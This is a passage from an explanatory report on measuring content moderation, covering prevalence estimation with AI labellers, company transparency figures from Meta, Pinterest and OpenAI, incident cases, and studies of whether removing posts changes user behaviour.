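θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the example above, (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives back the true 0.1%.

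Both r and f are estimates, and when violations are rare, a small error in f can make the corrected prevalence badly wrong. Suppose specialists check 10,000 harmless Pins and find that the model wrongly flagged ten. The 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.16%. With 100,000 harmless Pins and 100 false alarms, the range would narrow to between 0.08% and 0.12%. Specialists therefore have to spend most of their time checking harmless content, where they will rarely find an error.

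The correction can also produce a negative prevalence, which is impossible, when the measured prevalence is lower than f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model's false alarm rate was 3.2%, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. Such a zero means only that the true share was too low to measure.

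A labelling model with low recall causes the opposite problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked the work of AI agents that carried out transactions and caught only about a fifth of the defect types. In one test it flagged nothing, although defects were present. The correction could not recover the true rate, because it can only rescale the flags a model raises.

Even a reasonably good model gives unreliable estimates when its recall (r) is close to its false alarm rate (f), because the formula divides by r − f. If recall is 30% and the false alarm rate is 20%, the formula divides by 0.1, so any error in measured prevalence becomes ten times as large in the result.

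The error rates must also come from the same kind of content as the measurement. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this using language models that graded two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one grader's r − f was 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. Using error rates measured on one model's answers to correct both models' scores could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A platform would risk the same mistake if it measured error rates on English posts and used them to compare prevalence in English and Hindi.

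Fiedler found that an alternative method, PPI++, held up better when the labelling model was poor. It starts from the share of violations in a sample that people have labelled, then adjusts for how the model's labels on that sample compare with its labels on a larger one:

θ = human share + λ × (model's share in large sample − model's share in human-labelled sample)

The less informative the model's labels are, the closer λ gets to zero, and the more the estimate relies on the human labels. The drawback is that people need to label a fresh sample from each stream the platform wants to measure. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 human-labeled items would include only about ten violations.

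Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected prevalence. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate, f, exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. This is sensible for following trends as long as the error rates are stable, but about a tenth of the reported violations could be false alarms.

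### Checking the labelling model

Pinterest tests whether the error rates are stable by comparing the model's labels with two sets of human labels. Reviewers check a random part of each day's sample, and policy specialists maintain a gold set. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains how the gold set works.

Candidates for the gold set come from user reports and the daily prevalence samples. A small model estimates how similar each candidate is to items already in the set, and the specialists mostly label the least similar ones so that they don't spend their time on near-copies.

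Pinterest uses the gold set for two tests. It runs the labelling model on newly added items, and a drop in accuracy suggests that the model handles new content poorly. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the set. The result should stay the same, so a change points to a technical fault, such as a bug or an unannounced update to the model. Before Pinterest enforces a changed policy, specialists relabel the whole set to show how many items move from harmless to violating or back.

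The gold set is less useful for estimating f. Dobi and colleagues report that, on one policy's gold set, a majority vote of three language models had a false alarm rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. A labeller with a 2.7% false alarm rate on ordinary Pins would report a prevalence of about 2.7% even if the site had no violations. The false alarm rate on ordinary Pins is probably far lower because the gold set has many difficult cases, so an estimate of f should come from the random daily checks.

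The gold set is better for comparing labellers. Each figure in the table is a labeller's difference, in percentage points, from a single trained reviewer who is not a policy specialist, on the same policy.

| Labeller | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
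| Majority of three language models | −5.0 | −2.7 |

The language models are roughly as good as one reviewer but make different trade-offs. If Pinterest replaced Gemini with Claude, recall would fall by 18 points, and measured prevalence would fall too. Pinterest therefore keeps the same model version where it can and tests each new version on the gold set.

Errors that these checks miss carry over into other measurements that use the same labels. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest reuses the daily labels to estimate prevalence in about 100 product experiments at once. The system groups content by model score and uses the labels to estimate the share of each group that belongs to the category of interest. For each experiment, it then weights these shares by how much content from each group users saw. In about 300 comparisons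 with direct labelling, the system's 95% confidence interval contained the direct estimate 92% of the time.

The two estimates agree well, but both rely on labels from the same language model, so they share its mistakes. The cheaper method may also exaggerate the effect of changes that act directly on the scores. When Pinterest filtered out high-scoring content in one category, prevalence fell by 27% according to the cheaper method and 19% according to direct labelling, though that difference could be due to chance.

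### Keeping the moderation system up to date

Measurement can show that a moderation system is getting worse, but improving the system takes new labelled examples of the content it gets wrong, which are hard to find by random sampling. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 0.04% of the prompts sampled while OpenAI was building an early version of its free moderation classifier involved self-harm. At that rate, a random batch of 2,000 prompts would probably contain at most one.

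OpenAI combined three ways of choosing content to label. It took some items at random, some with high scores from the current model, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the items chosen this way contained a violation in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Depending on the category, the method found 10 to 22 times as many violations for the same number of labels.

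Labels from real traffic greatly improved a classifier initially trained on about 159,000 public and synthetic examples. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of OpenAI's own traffic to the training data raised average precision on that traffic from 0.09 to 0.62 for self-harm and from 0.55 to 0.84 for hate.

Markov and colleagues also looked for wrong labels in the training data. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to check the labels in the other half. Auditors reviewed a sample of the labels that differed from the models' predictions. If more than 30% of the sample was wrong, people relabelled all the items where the label and prediction differed. This method finds careless mistakes but misses consistent ones, because both models would learn them.

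Choosing items by score can miss harmful posts in a similar way. If the current model confidently rates a new slang term as harmless, posts with that term will have neither high nor uncertain scores. Only the random sample could include them, and it would contain very few. User reports help because they do not depend on the model.

A platform can test a new classifier on live content in a silent trial, or shadow mode, where the old model continues to moderate while the new one scores the same posts without acting on them. Suppose that out of a million posts, the new model alone flags 1,500 and the old model alone flags 500. Reviewers need to label only these 2,000 posts to compare the two. If 600 of the new model's extra flags and 300 of the old model's are correct, switching would catch 300 more violations and raise 700 more false alarms. The trial cannot measure recall, because nobody reviews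 the posts that both models passed. It also can't show how users would change their wording once the new model began removing their posts.

OpenAI runs a related test on unreleased chatbots. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains that the company takes real past conversations and has the new model rewrite only the next reply. Researchers count how often a given problem occurs, then count again after release to check the prediction. OpenAI tried this on four models, and The Decoder describes the method as successful. However, the test covers only one reply, and in a real conversation the user's next message would depend on that reply.

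A new model also needs a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Developers should set the threshold on a random or correctly reweighted sample of live content. The examples collected for training would make precision look too high, because violations are much more common among them than in live traffic. Developers should then check the threshold on content from a different day, since the sample used to choose it will tend to make it look better than it is.

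Test sets need replacing too, because people use chatbots differently than they did a few years ago. Another reason is that public collections such as WildChat contain only conversations that users volunteered to share, which OpenAI suspects underrepresent sensitive topics.

Developers often add recent failures to a test set, which makes the set harder but less representative. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not reflect average traffic. This also favours the new model when it is compared with an old one, because the test contains the old model's known failures but few of the new model's.

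OpenAI's 2025 results allow a rough check of how much this matters. Unwanted replies fell after an update to GPT-5. The table compares the fall on the company's hard test sets, calculated from its published scores, with the company's estimate of the fall in real traffic.

| Topic | Hard test set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% |
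| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% |

The hard tests showed larger improvements for two topics and a slightly smaller one for the third. All three results were in the right direction, but a developer could not use them to predict how large the improvement would be in real use.

### Appeals and sampled decisions

When a platform removes a post by mistake, its author can appeal, and a successful appeal gives the platform a corrected label with little extra work. Appeals are still a poor measure of how often the platform is wrong. People cannot appeal a demotion they never notice. Some users do not appeal because they give up, do not understand the process or no longer care about the post, while others appeal removals that were clearly correct.

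Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 20% of the wrongly treated users appeal and 4% of the others do, there will be 560 appeals. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they will restore 200 posts. That is about 36% of appeals and 2% of removals, while the true error rate is 10%. Changing the appeal button could alter both figures even if the quality of moderation stayed the same.

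Meta's *Precision* describes a better method, in which the company samples the content it has acted on and has people label it again, whether or not anyone appealed. Some items are reviewed by two people, with a third settling any disagreement. Appeals are still useful for finding particular kinds of mistakes, such as a rule that catches one community's ordinary slang.

A platform can't tell from appeals or precision how much it missed. Wei and colleagues show that it can estimate recall by combining its removals with a random sample of the posts still online. If it correctly removes 54,000 posts in a month, and a sample of the 100 million still online suggests that 0.05% of those posts are violating, it has missed about 50,000. Its recall is 54,000 out of 104,000, or 52%. Like other recall figures, this one is based on posts instead of views and doesn't account for delays in removal.

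The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, but does not define the word. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall. They are right that a single accuracy figure would be nearly useless because violations are so rare. They also show that platforms can estimate recall from fewer labelled posts if they sample more heavily from posts with high classifier scores and reweight the results to correct for it.

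### What prevalence cannot measure

Pinterest does not disclose its absolute prevalence levels or the labelling model's error rates for each policy. Outsiders can reproduce the published simulation and confirm that the statistical method works, but they cannot tell whether a given kind of violation accounts for 0.01% or 1% of views on the site.

Even Pinterest's own staff could overlook a mistake that its models share. The company reduces this risk by using separate models for labelling and enforcement, but both may fail to recognise the same new code word. Posts with that word would get low risk scores, so the system would rarely sample them, and the language model would label any it did sample as harmless. Human checks could find the problem, but if such posts made up 0.01% of views, a random check of 1,000 views would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

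Prevalence also depends on a policy that the platform writes. If a company narrowed its definition of graphic violence so that a third of the violating views became acceptable, prevalence would fall by a third, even though users would see the same content. Pinterest records which version of a policy each label followed and sometimes relabels old samples so that it can compare prevalence over time under the same policy. Readers of a public report can make that comparison only if the company publishes figures under both versions.

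An average doesn't show how violating views are spread across users. If a site has 100,000 violating views in a day, they could be one view each for 100,000 people or 100 views each for 1,000 people. Ofcom notes that published figures give little information about how concentrated these views are, or about differences between countries and age groups. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring *user reach*, the share of daily users who saw at least one violation, but leave the method to future work. Meta's figure excludes private messages, where some of the most serious abuse takes place.

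Meta states that its measure assumes harm is proportional to views. This assumption is reasonable for comparing two months under the same policy, if the content and audience are similar. It is much weaker for judging injury, because a view of a post that encourages self-harm counts the same whether the viewer is a researcher or a teenager in crisis.

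## Company figures and incident reports

Platforms publish some of their internal measurements, usually the number of items they removed, the share they found before any user complained, prevalence, and the share of removals that were mistakes. These figures all come from data that only the company holds. News reports and lawsuits sometimes describe the same system differently.

### The proactive rate

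Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a *proactive rate* for each policy, which is the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before people reported it:

proactive rate = violating items removed before any report / all violating items removed

This fraction leaves out violating items that stay up. Suppose users post 10,000 violating items in a month, and the platform's own systems find 1,900 of them. The table shows how changing only the reporting process affects the rate.

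| | Starting point | Reporting gets harder | Reporting gets easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed before any report | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Removed after a report | 100 | 20 | 600 |
| Left up | 8,000 | 8,080 | 7,500 |
| Proactive rate | 95% | 99% | 76% |
| Recall | 20% | 19% | 25% |

At the starting point, 95% of removals are proactive, but 80% of violating items stay up. This 20% recall is plausible, since the audit of Bluesky estimated recall there at about 22%. Making reporting easier gets 500 more violating items removed but lowers the proactive rate from 95% to 76%.

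Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the European Commission described millions of scam ads that had generated billions of impressions in the EU, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It also preliminarily found that Meta had not given users adequate tools for reporting such ads, which Meta can still contest. The two sets of figures are compatible, because the 92% covers only ads that Meta removed. Poor reporting tools would also have raised that percentage, since users would have reported fewer ads before Meta removed them.

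CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reports that, according to the EU's technology chief, people needed up to 20 clicks to report an illegal post before Meta promised a simpler process. If the new process works, Meta's proactive rate may fall even as its moderation improves.

The rate also doesn't measure how quickly Meta removes content. An ad that Meta removes after a million views counts as a proactive success if none of the viewers reported it.

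A company can also detect a scam and choose not to act, which a benchmark of its classifier would not reveal. According to internal documents summarised in OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), Meta's systems blocked ads only when the estimated probability of fraud was at least 95%. If those estimates were well calibrated, nine out of ten ads that scored 90% would have been fraudulent, and all ten would have run. A strict threshold protects honest advertisers, but it also protects revenue, and the documents reportedly put income from scam and illegal ads at up to 10% of Meta's annual total.

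### The latest prevalence figures

Prevalence, which platforms estimate from random samples of views, does count the content they missed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes it as stable in most areas between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with these exceptions:

| Content | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
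| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

The fall in views of nudity, about three fewer violating views in every 10,000, is the best public evidence that Meta's new AI systems reduced exposure to any kind of violating content. But Meta had announced in March that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well, and that its next reports would reflect this, so some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring.

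Changes in labelling have had effects of this size before. Measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. It gave a similar reason for several increases the quarter before. Across these reports, Meta attributes falls in prevalence to its technology and rises to labelling or outside events. Each explanation may be right, but to show it, Meta would have to relabel an old sample, as Pinterest sometimes does.

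YouTube made a similar claim when it introduced its measure, the violative view rate, in April 2021. The rate had fallen from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.16–0.18% in late 2020, and YouTube attributed much of the drop to machine learning. The rate combines violations of YouTube's different policies, so it can't be compared with Meta's separate figures for nudity and violence.

Users can also see more abuse while prevalence stays stable. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta had loosened its speech rules in January 2025, so some of these comments may no longer count as violations. The group also used its own definition of hate and counted comments instead of views, so its figure does not prove that Meta's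 is wrong.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Meta measures wrongful removals by *enforcement precision*, the share of removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram.

Meta also reports the same mistakes as a share of everything people post, which makes them look much rarer. By this measure, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The company gives the total only as "hundreds of billions" of items a quarter. If the total was 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals in three months.

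Precision can rise because a platform gets better at recognising violations, or because it stops removing doubtful posts. Meta cut back its enforcement in 2025, when it decided to concentrate its automated searches on illegal content and the most severe violations. A study by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% that year, according to ufm.dk's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. A cut that large could well raise precision without any improvement in the classifiers.

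Quarterly averages can hide short failures, too. In late 2025 a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company calls a very brief period. Meta still described its overall rate of mistakes as consistent.

The Digital Services Act goes further than these voluntary reports by requiring platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets common templates for the reports. The largest platforms must now give accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language. This partly answers Wei and colleagues' complaint that the law left "accuracy" undefined, and the breakdown by language could show when a classifier works in German but fails in Maltese.

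However, the companies still calculate the figures themselves, and some figures cover more than one service. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) says the company could not always provide data for Facebook alone.

Other European figures come from disputes. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the law took effect, and the platforms reversed about 50 million (30%). Users can then go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, also hears complaints about content that a platform refused to remove. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 70% of decisions to leave reported hate speech up, with rates ranging from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says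 social media giants hate taking down hate speech*.

| Figure | Who judged the decision | Which decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9% of removals wrong | People working for Meta | A sample of Meta's removals |
| 30% reversed | The platform that made the decision | Those that users appealed |
| 52% overturned | Independent dispute bodies | Those that users took outside the platform |
| 70% overturned | Appeals Centre Europe | Refusals to remove reported hate speech, when someone disputed them |

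The percentages differ so much largely because they cover different decisions, and disputed removals are no more typical than appealed ones. The 8–9% figure covers ordinary removals, but it relies on Meta's assessment of its own decisions under its own policy.

More than three quarters of the rulings in the Appeals Centre's first report went against the platforms, but TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* notes that these include cases in which the platform never sent the content and the user won by default. The Centre overturned those decisions without reviewing the post, so the rulings are evidence that the platform did not cooperate, but not that its original decision was wrong.

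### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more of its enforcement to advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It said each system would take over only after consistently outperforming existing methods. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Financial Times reported that the share would pass 90% for some formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

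The March announcement included several test results:

| Result | What it measures | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught as by review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes | Detection and errors under one policy | The number of items, the languages, and who judged them |
| 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | Extra detections | The total number of attempts |
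| User reports about the most impersonated celebrities down by over 80% | Complaints | Whether impersonators moved on to less famous people |
| Views of ads with scams and other serious violations down by 7% | Exposure | The length of the test and what it was compared with |

The fall in views is the result closest to a reduction in harm. It is also by far the smallest, perhaps because most of the extra scams would have reached few people.

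In November, Meta employees described the change to the Guardian as "a mess". According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they said the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and often take down posts that break no rule. They also said users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed, partly because Meta has disbanded some of the teams that used to help. In September, a former Meta trainer had told Burne (2026), in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*, that human reviewers remain essential.

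Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. These gains are far smaller than the March result, which covered only the sexual solicitation policy and was evidently not typical.

It is unclear what Meta counts as a mistake. Suppose a test contains 1,000 violating posts. Human reviewers find 900, miss 100, and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. An AI system that finds 10% more violations would find 990 and miss 10.

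| | Human reviewers | AI, if "mistakes" means wrongful removals | AI, if "mistakes" also includes misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 87 | 164 |
| Mistakes, as defined | 100 (or 200 with misses) | 87 | 174 |

Both versions of the AI make 13% fewer mistakes than people, but wrongful removals fall by 13% in one and rise by 64% in the other. Meta's wording suggests that by "mistakes" it means wrongful removals, but it should say so explicitly.

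Even on the favourable reading, the staff could be right about languages other than English. Suppose people wrongly judge 10% of the posts they review in every language. If AI is wrong on 7.4% of posts in the languages that make up 90% of the work, and on 20% in the rest, its average error rate is 8.7%, 13% lower than people's. Speakers of the remaining languages would see twice as many mistakes as before. Meta's new systems operate in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas coverage was previously about 80 languages, but this doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

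Neither side's evidence is conclusive. The employees are anonymous, are likely to hear about failures more often than about correct decisions, and may resent the job cuts. Meta wants to justify a change it has already largely made. It says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, but it has not published how it chose the posts, how many there were, or whether the "humans" in the 13% claim are those experts or ordinary contractors.

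A convincing comparison would have AI and ordinary human reviewers judge the same random sample of live posts, including posts that neither people nor AI had flagged. Policy experts would then decide each case without knowing who had given which verdict, and Meta would report missed violations and wrongful removals separately for each language.

Meta would need to check roughly 8,000 removals by people and another 8,000 by AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful removals from 10% to 8.7% of all removals. Doing this for each of 30 languages would take about 480,000 checks, though fewer would be needed if people and AI had judged the same posts. The checks would take a lot of expert time, but there would be few of them compared with the number of decisions Meta is handing over. Meta would also need to repeat the comparison after deployment, because its figures come from tests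 and the staff complaints are about the live system.

### When a flag does not prevent harm

Company figures mostly stop at the company's own action. Court cases and news reports sometimes follow a single person further.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. It also alleges that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. OpenAI denies responsibility. It replied in court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively.

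If the figures in the complaint are right, a benchmark of single messages would count those flags as successes. It would not test whether the system combined them, which is what mattered. A user who sends 377 flagged messages calls for a different response than 377 users who send one each, but a classifier that scores each message separately treats the two cases the same. The parties also disagree about what counts as action. A reply that recommends a helpline is a kind of intervention, but a count of such replies does not show whether any of them helped.

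In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who shot and killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Automated tools and human investigators had flagged the account for misuse connected with violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff discussed whether to alert the police. OpenAI said the activity had not met its standard for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and that it contacted the police after the attack. The company later said it had found a second account belonging to the shooter.

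The ban would count as a success in a tally of enforcement actions. It kept one account off ChatGPT, but it could not make the person less dangerous, and nobody can know whether calling the police would have done so. Lowering the standard for referrals would also lead to more wrongful referrals. Suppose ten out of ten million users are planning an attack. A rule that identifies nine of them and wrongly refers only 0.01% of everyone else would also give the police the names of about 1,000 harmless people.

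Wrongful enforcement can also cause harm. On 17 October 2026, Instagram took down the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, on the weekend of a national day of protest. Many users suspected political censorship. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* that Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the takedown a mistake and first attributed it to a surge in the account's activity. The next day, Stone said someone had used a tool based on the AI model Claude to read profiles, posts and hashtags through the account. Reading had roughly quadrupled in short bursts, and Meta's security systems mistook this activity for a bot's.

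This case is unusually well documented because Meta admitted the error and named the trigger, although outsiders have only Meta's account of the cause. None of the tests of content classifiers would have caught the problem, because the system was reacting to how fast the account was reading, not to anything it had posted. The timing also made the error far more harmful than its duration suggests. In Meta's precision figures, if they cover such cases at all, it would count no more than the wrongful removal of a holiday photo.

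One such case can prove that a safeguard can fail in a particular way, and often shows where, but it cannot show how often that happens. Journalists and lawyers learn of a flagged account after a death or a public outcry, and seldom hear about accounts where an intervention worked or where nothing would have happened anyway. Suppose reporters uncover five deaths in a year that followed repeated flags. That could be five out of 50 accounts with similar flags, or five out of 500,000, and a company should respond very differently to each. OpenAI could supply the missing number by publishing how many accounts receive repeated high-confidence flags. It could also publish what share of them a person reviews and how long the review takes.

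## Experiments on whether moderation reduces harm

An incident report describes what happened to someone, but not what would have happened to them under different moderation. Researchers estimate this by comparing people whose posts or feeds a system moderated with similar people whose posts or feeds it left alone, though similar people are hard to find.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

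The simplest study compares users' behaviour before and after a platform removes one of their posts, and it will nearly always make moderation look effective. Suppose 1,000 users each break the rules at random in one week out of ten, and the platform warns the 100 or so who break them this week. Only about 10 of those users will break a rule next week. This 90% fall would have happened without any warnings, an effect called regression to the mean.

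*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examines ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human moderators removed 22,788 comments between 2015 and early 2018. The researchers first compared the ten comments users wrote before a removal with the ten they wrote after it. Users broke fewer rules and swore less afterwards. But their rule-breaking had been rising before the removal, so they may have been angriest when they wrote the removed comment, and might have calmed down anyway.

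The researchers then made use of the moderators' delays. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. The researchers matched each of these users with someone whose own offending comment stayed up slightly longer:

effect of removal = (change in users whose comment has just come down) − (change over the same period in users whose comment is still up)

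Both groups have recently written something bad enough to remove, so both should be calming down at about the same rate. In this comparison, removal still reduced rule-breaking, both in the same discussion and elsewhere on the forum, but the difference in swearing was no longer significant. A before-and-after study would have attributed the drop in swearing to moderation, which may not have caused it.

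Even the result on rule-breaking has a possible flaw, because the researchers counted a comment as breaking the rules if moderators removed it. A moderator who opens a discussion to delete one comment may also delete the same user's other bad comments, and not look again for hours. Comments written after that visit would seem to break fewer rules. This problem is less likely to explain the improvement in other discussions. The study also covers only users who stayed, and people were somewhat more likely to leave the forum after a removal.

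Random assignment avoids most of these problems. If a coin toss decides whose posts are removed, the two groups will start out equally angry on average. Platforms are reluctant to do this with content they believe is harmful, because half of it would stay up.

### Facebook's deletion threshold

An automated system's score threshold can work almost like random assignment, without anyone running an experiment. If a platform deletes comments that score 0.95 or more, a comment that scores 0.951 is almost the same as one that scores 0.949, but the platform deletes only the first. Any sudden change in later behaviour at that threshold is probably due to the deletion. This method is called *regression discontinuity*.

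*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studies 412 million comments that American adults posted publicly on Facebook in the summer of 2022. Cheng worked at Meta. The study covers one classifier, which scores comments for violence and incitement. If a comment scores above one threshold, Facebook hides it from anyone who has not chosen to see all comments. If it scores above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes it and warns the author, or suspends the author for a day if they have offended recently.

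The threshold does not settle every case. Facebook may delete a lower-scoring comment after a user reports it, and other systems may spare a higher-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

effect of deletion = (jump in later violations at the threshold) / (jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold)

If the share of content deleted rises by 50 percentage points at the threshold and later violations fall by an average of 0.06 per user, a deletion reduces a user's later violations by an average of 0.12 (0.06 / 0.5).

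The table shows the main results. "Violations" are later comments that Facebook itself hid or deleted, and short threads had at most 20 comments before the one in question.

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Violations by other people in short threads | – | −0.88 | −1.53 to −0.22 |
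| Comments in short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| Violations in longer threads | – | +2.3 | −3.0 to +7.6 |
| First offenders' violations, 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| First offenders' violations, 28 days | – | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |
| First offenders' posts and comments, 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| First offenders' posts and comments, 28 days | – | −2.0 | −10.1 to +6.1 |

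Deleting one comment early in a discussion prevented roughly one later violation, mostly by people other than the deleted comment's author. This suggests that threats provoke more threats. But discussions also became about half as long, while the share of later comments that broke the rules fell from about 5.4% to about 3.8%, so much of the benefit may have come from people commenting less. In longer threads, the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether deletion helped or hurt.

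After a deletion, first offenders committed about half as many violations in the following week. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe this effect as long-lasting because the reduction was still there after 28 days. However, the 28-day figure is a running total, and about 0.12 of the 0.19 violations prevented over that period belong to the first week. The deterrent seems to have weakened quickly, though the comparison is rough because the samples for the two periods differ. Repeat offenders also had 0.28 fewer violations over the 28 days after a deletion.

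Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour. In short threads, the interval for violations runs from −0.10 to +0.14, which rules out an effect as large as deletion's. Hiding may still protect readers because fewer people see the comment, but the study did not measure views.

The researchers ran the same analysis on behaviour before each comment, which deletion could not have changed, and found no significant jumps. This makes the comparison at the threshold convincing, but the effect of deletion may differ far from the threshold. People who post the most blatant threats may care less about a warning, and a lower threshold would catch milder comments, whose writers might resent the deletion. Comments just below the deletion threshold are already hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding instead of with doing nothing, and may understate the full effect of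 deletion.

### Reporting hate speech on Twitter

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, ran a randomised experiment without needing Twitter's cooperation. He found hateful posts and reported a random selection of them, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The users who wrote the reported posts stayed as active as before and were just as likely to post hate again.

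This result may be consistent with the Facebook study, because reporting a post is a much weaker intervention than deleting it. If reporting raised the chance of removal from 10% to 30%, and removal made authors five percentage points less likely to post hate again, reporting would make them only one point less likely to do so. An experiment could easily miss a change that small. Facebook's system also acted as soon as someone commented, while Twitter had to process a report first.

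When a hateful tweet attacked another user in a reply, reporting it increased the time the attacked user spent on Twitter by 13 minutes a week, or 13%, according to ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022). These users may have felt safer, or may have been avoiding a hostile conversation before, but spending more time on Twitter does not prove they were better off. In a second experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), changing people's beliefs about how much content Twitter removes did not change their willingness to take a break from social media, the study's measure of how much they valued it.

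### Hiding toxic posts from volunteers

When a platform removes a post, it usually both protects readers and punishes the author. A browser extension can isolate the effect on readers by hiding posts on one volunteer's screen while everyone else still sees them. The author doesn't learn that a post was hidden, and the platform's recommendation algorithm receives no record of it.

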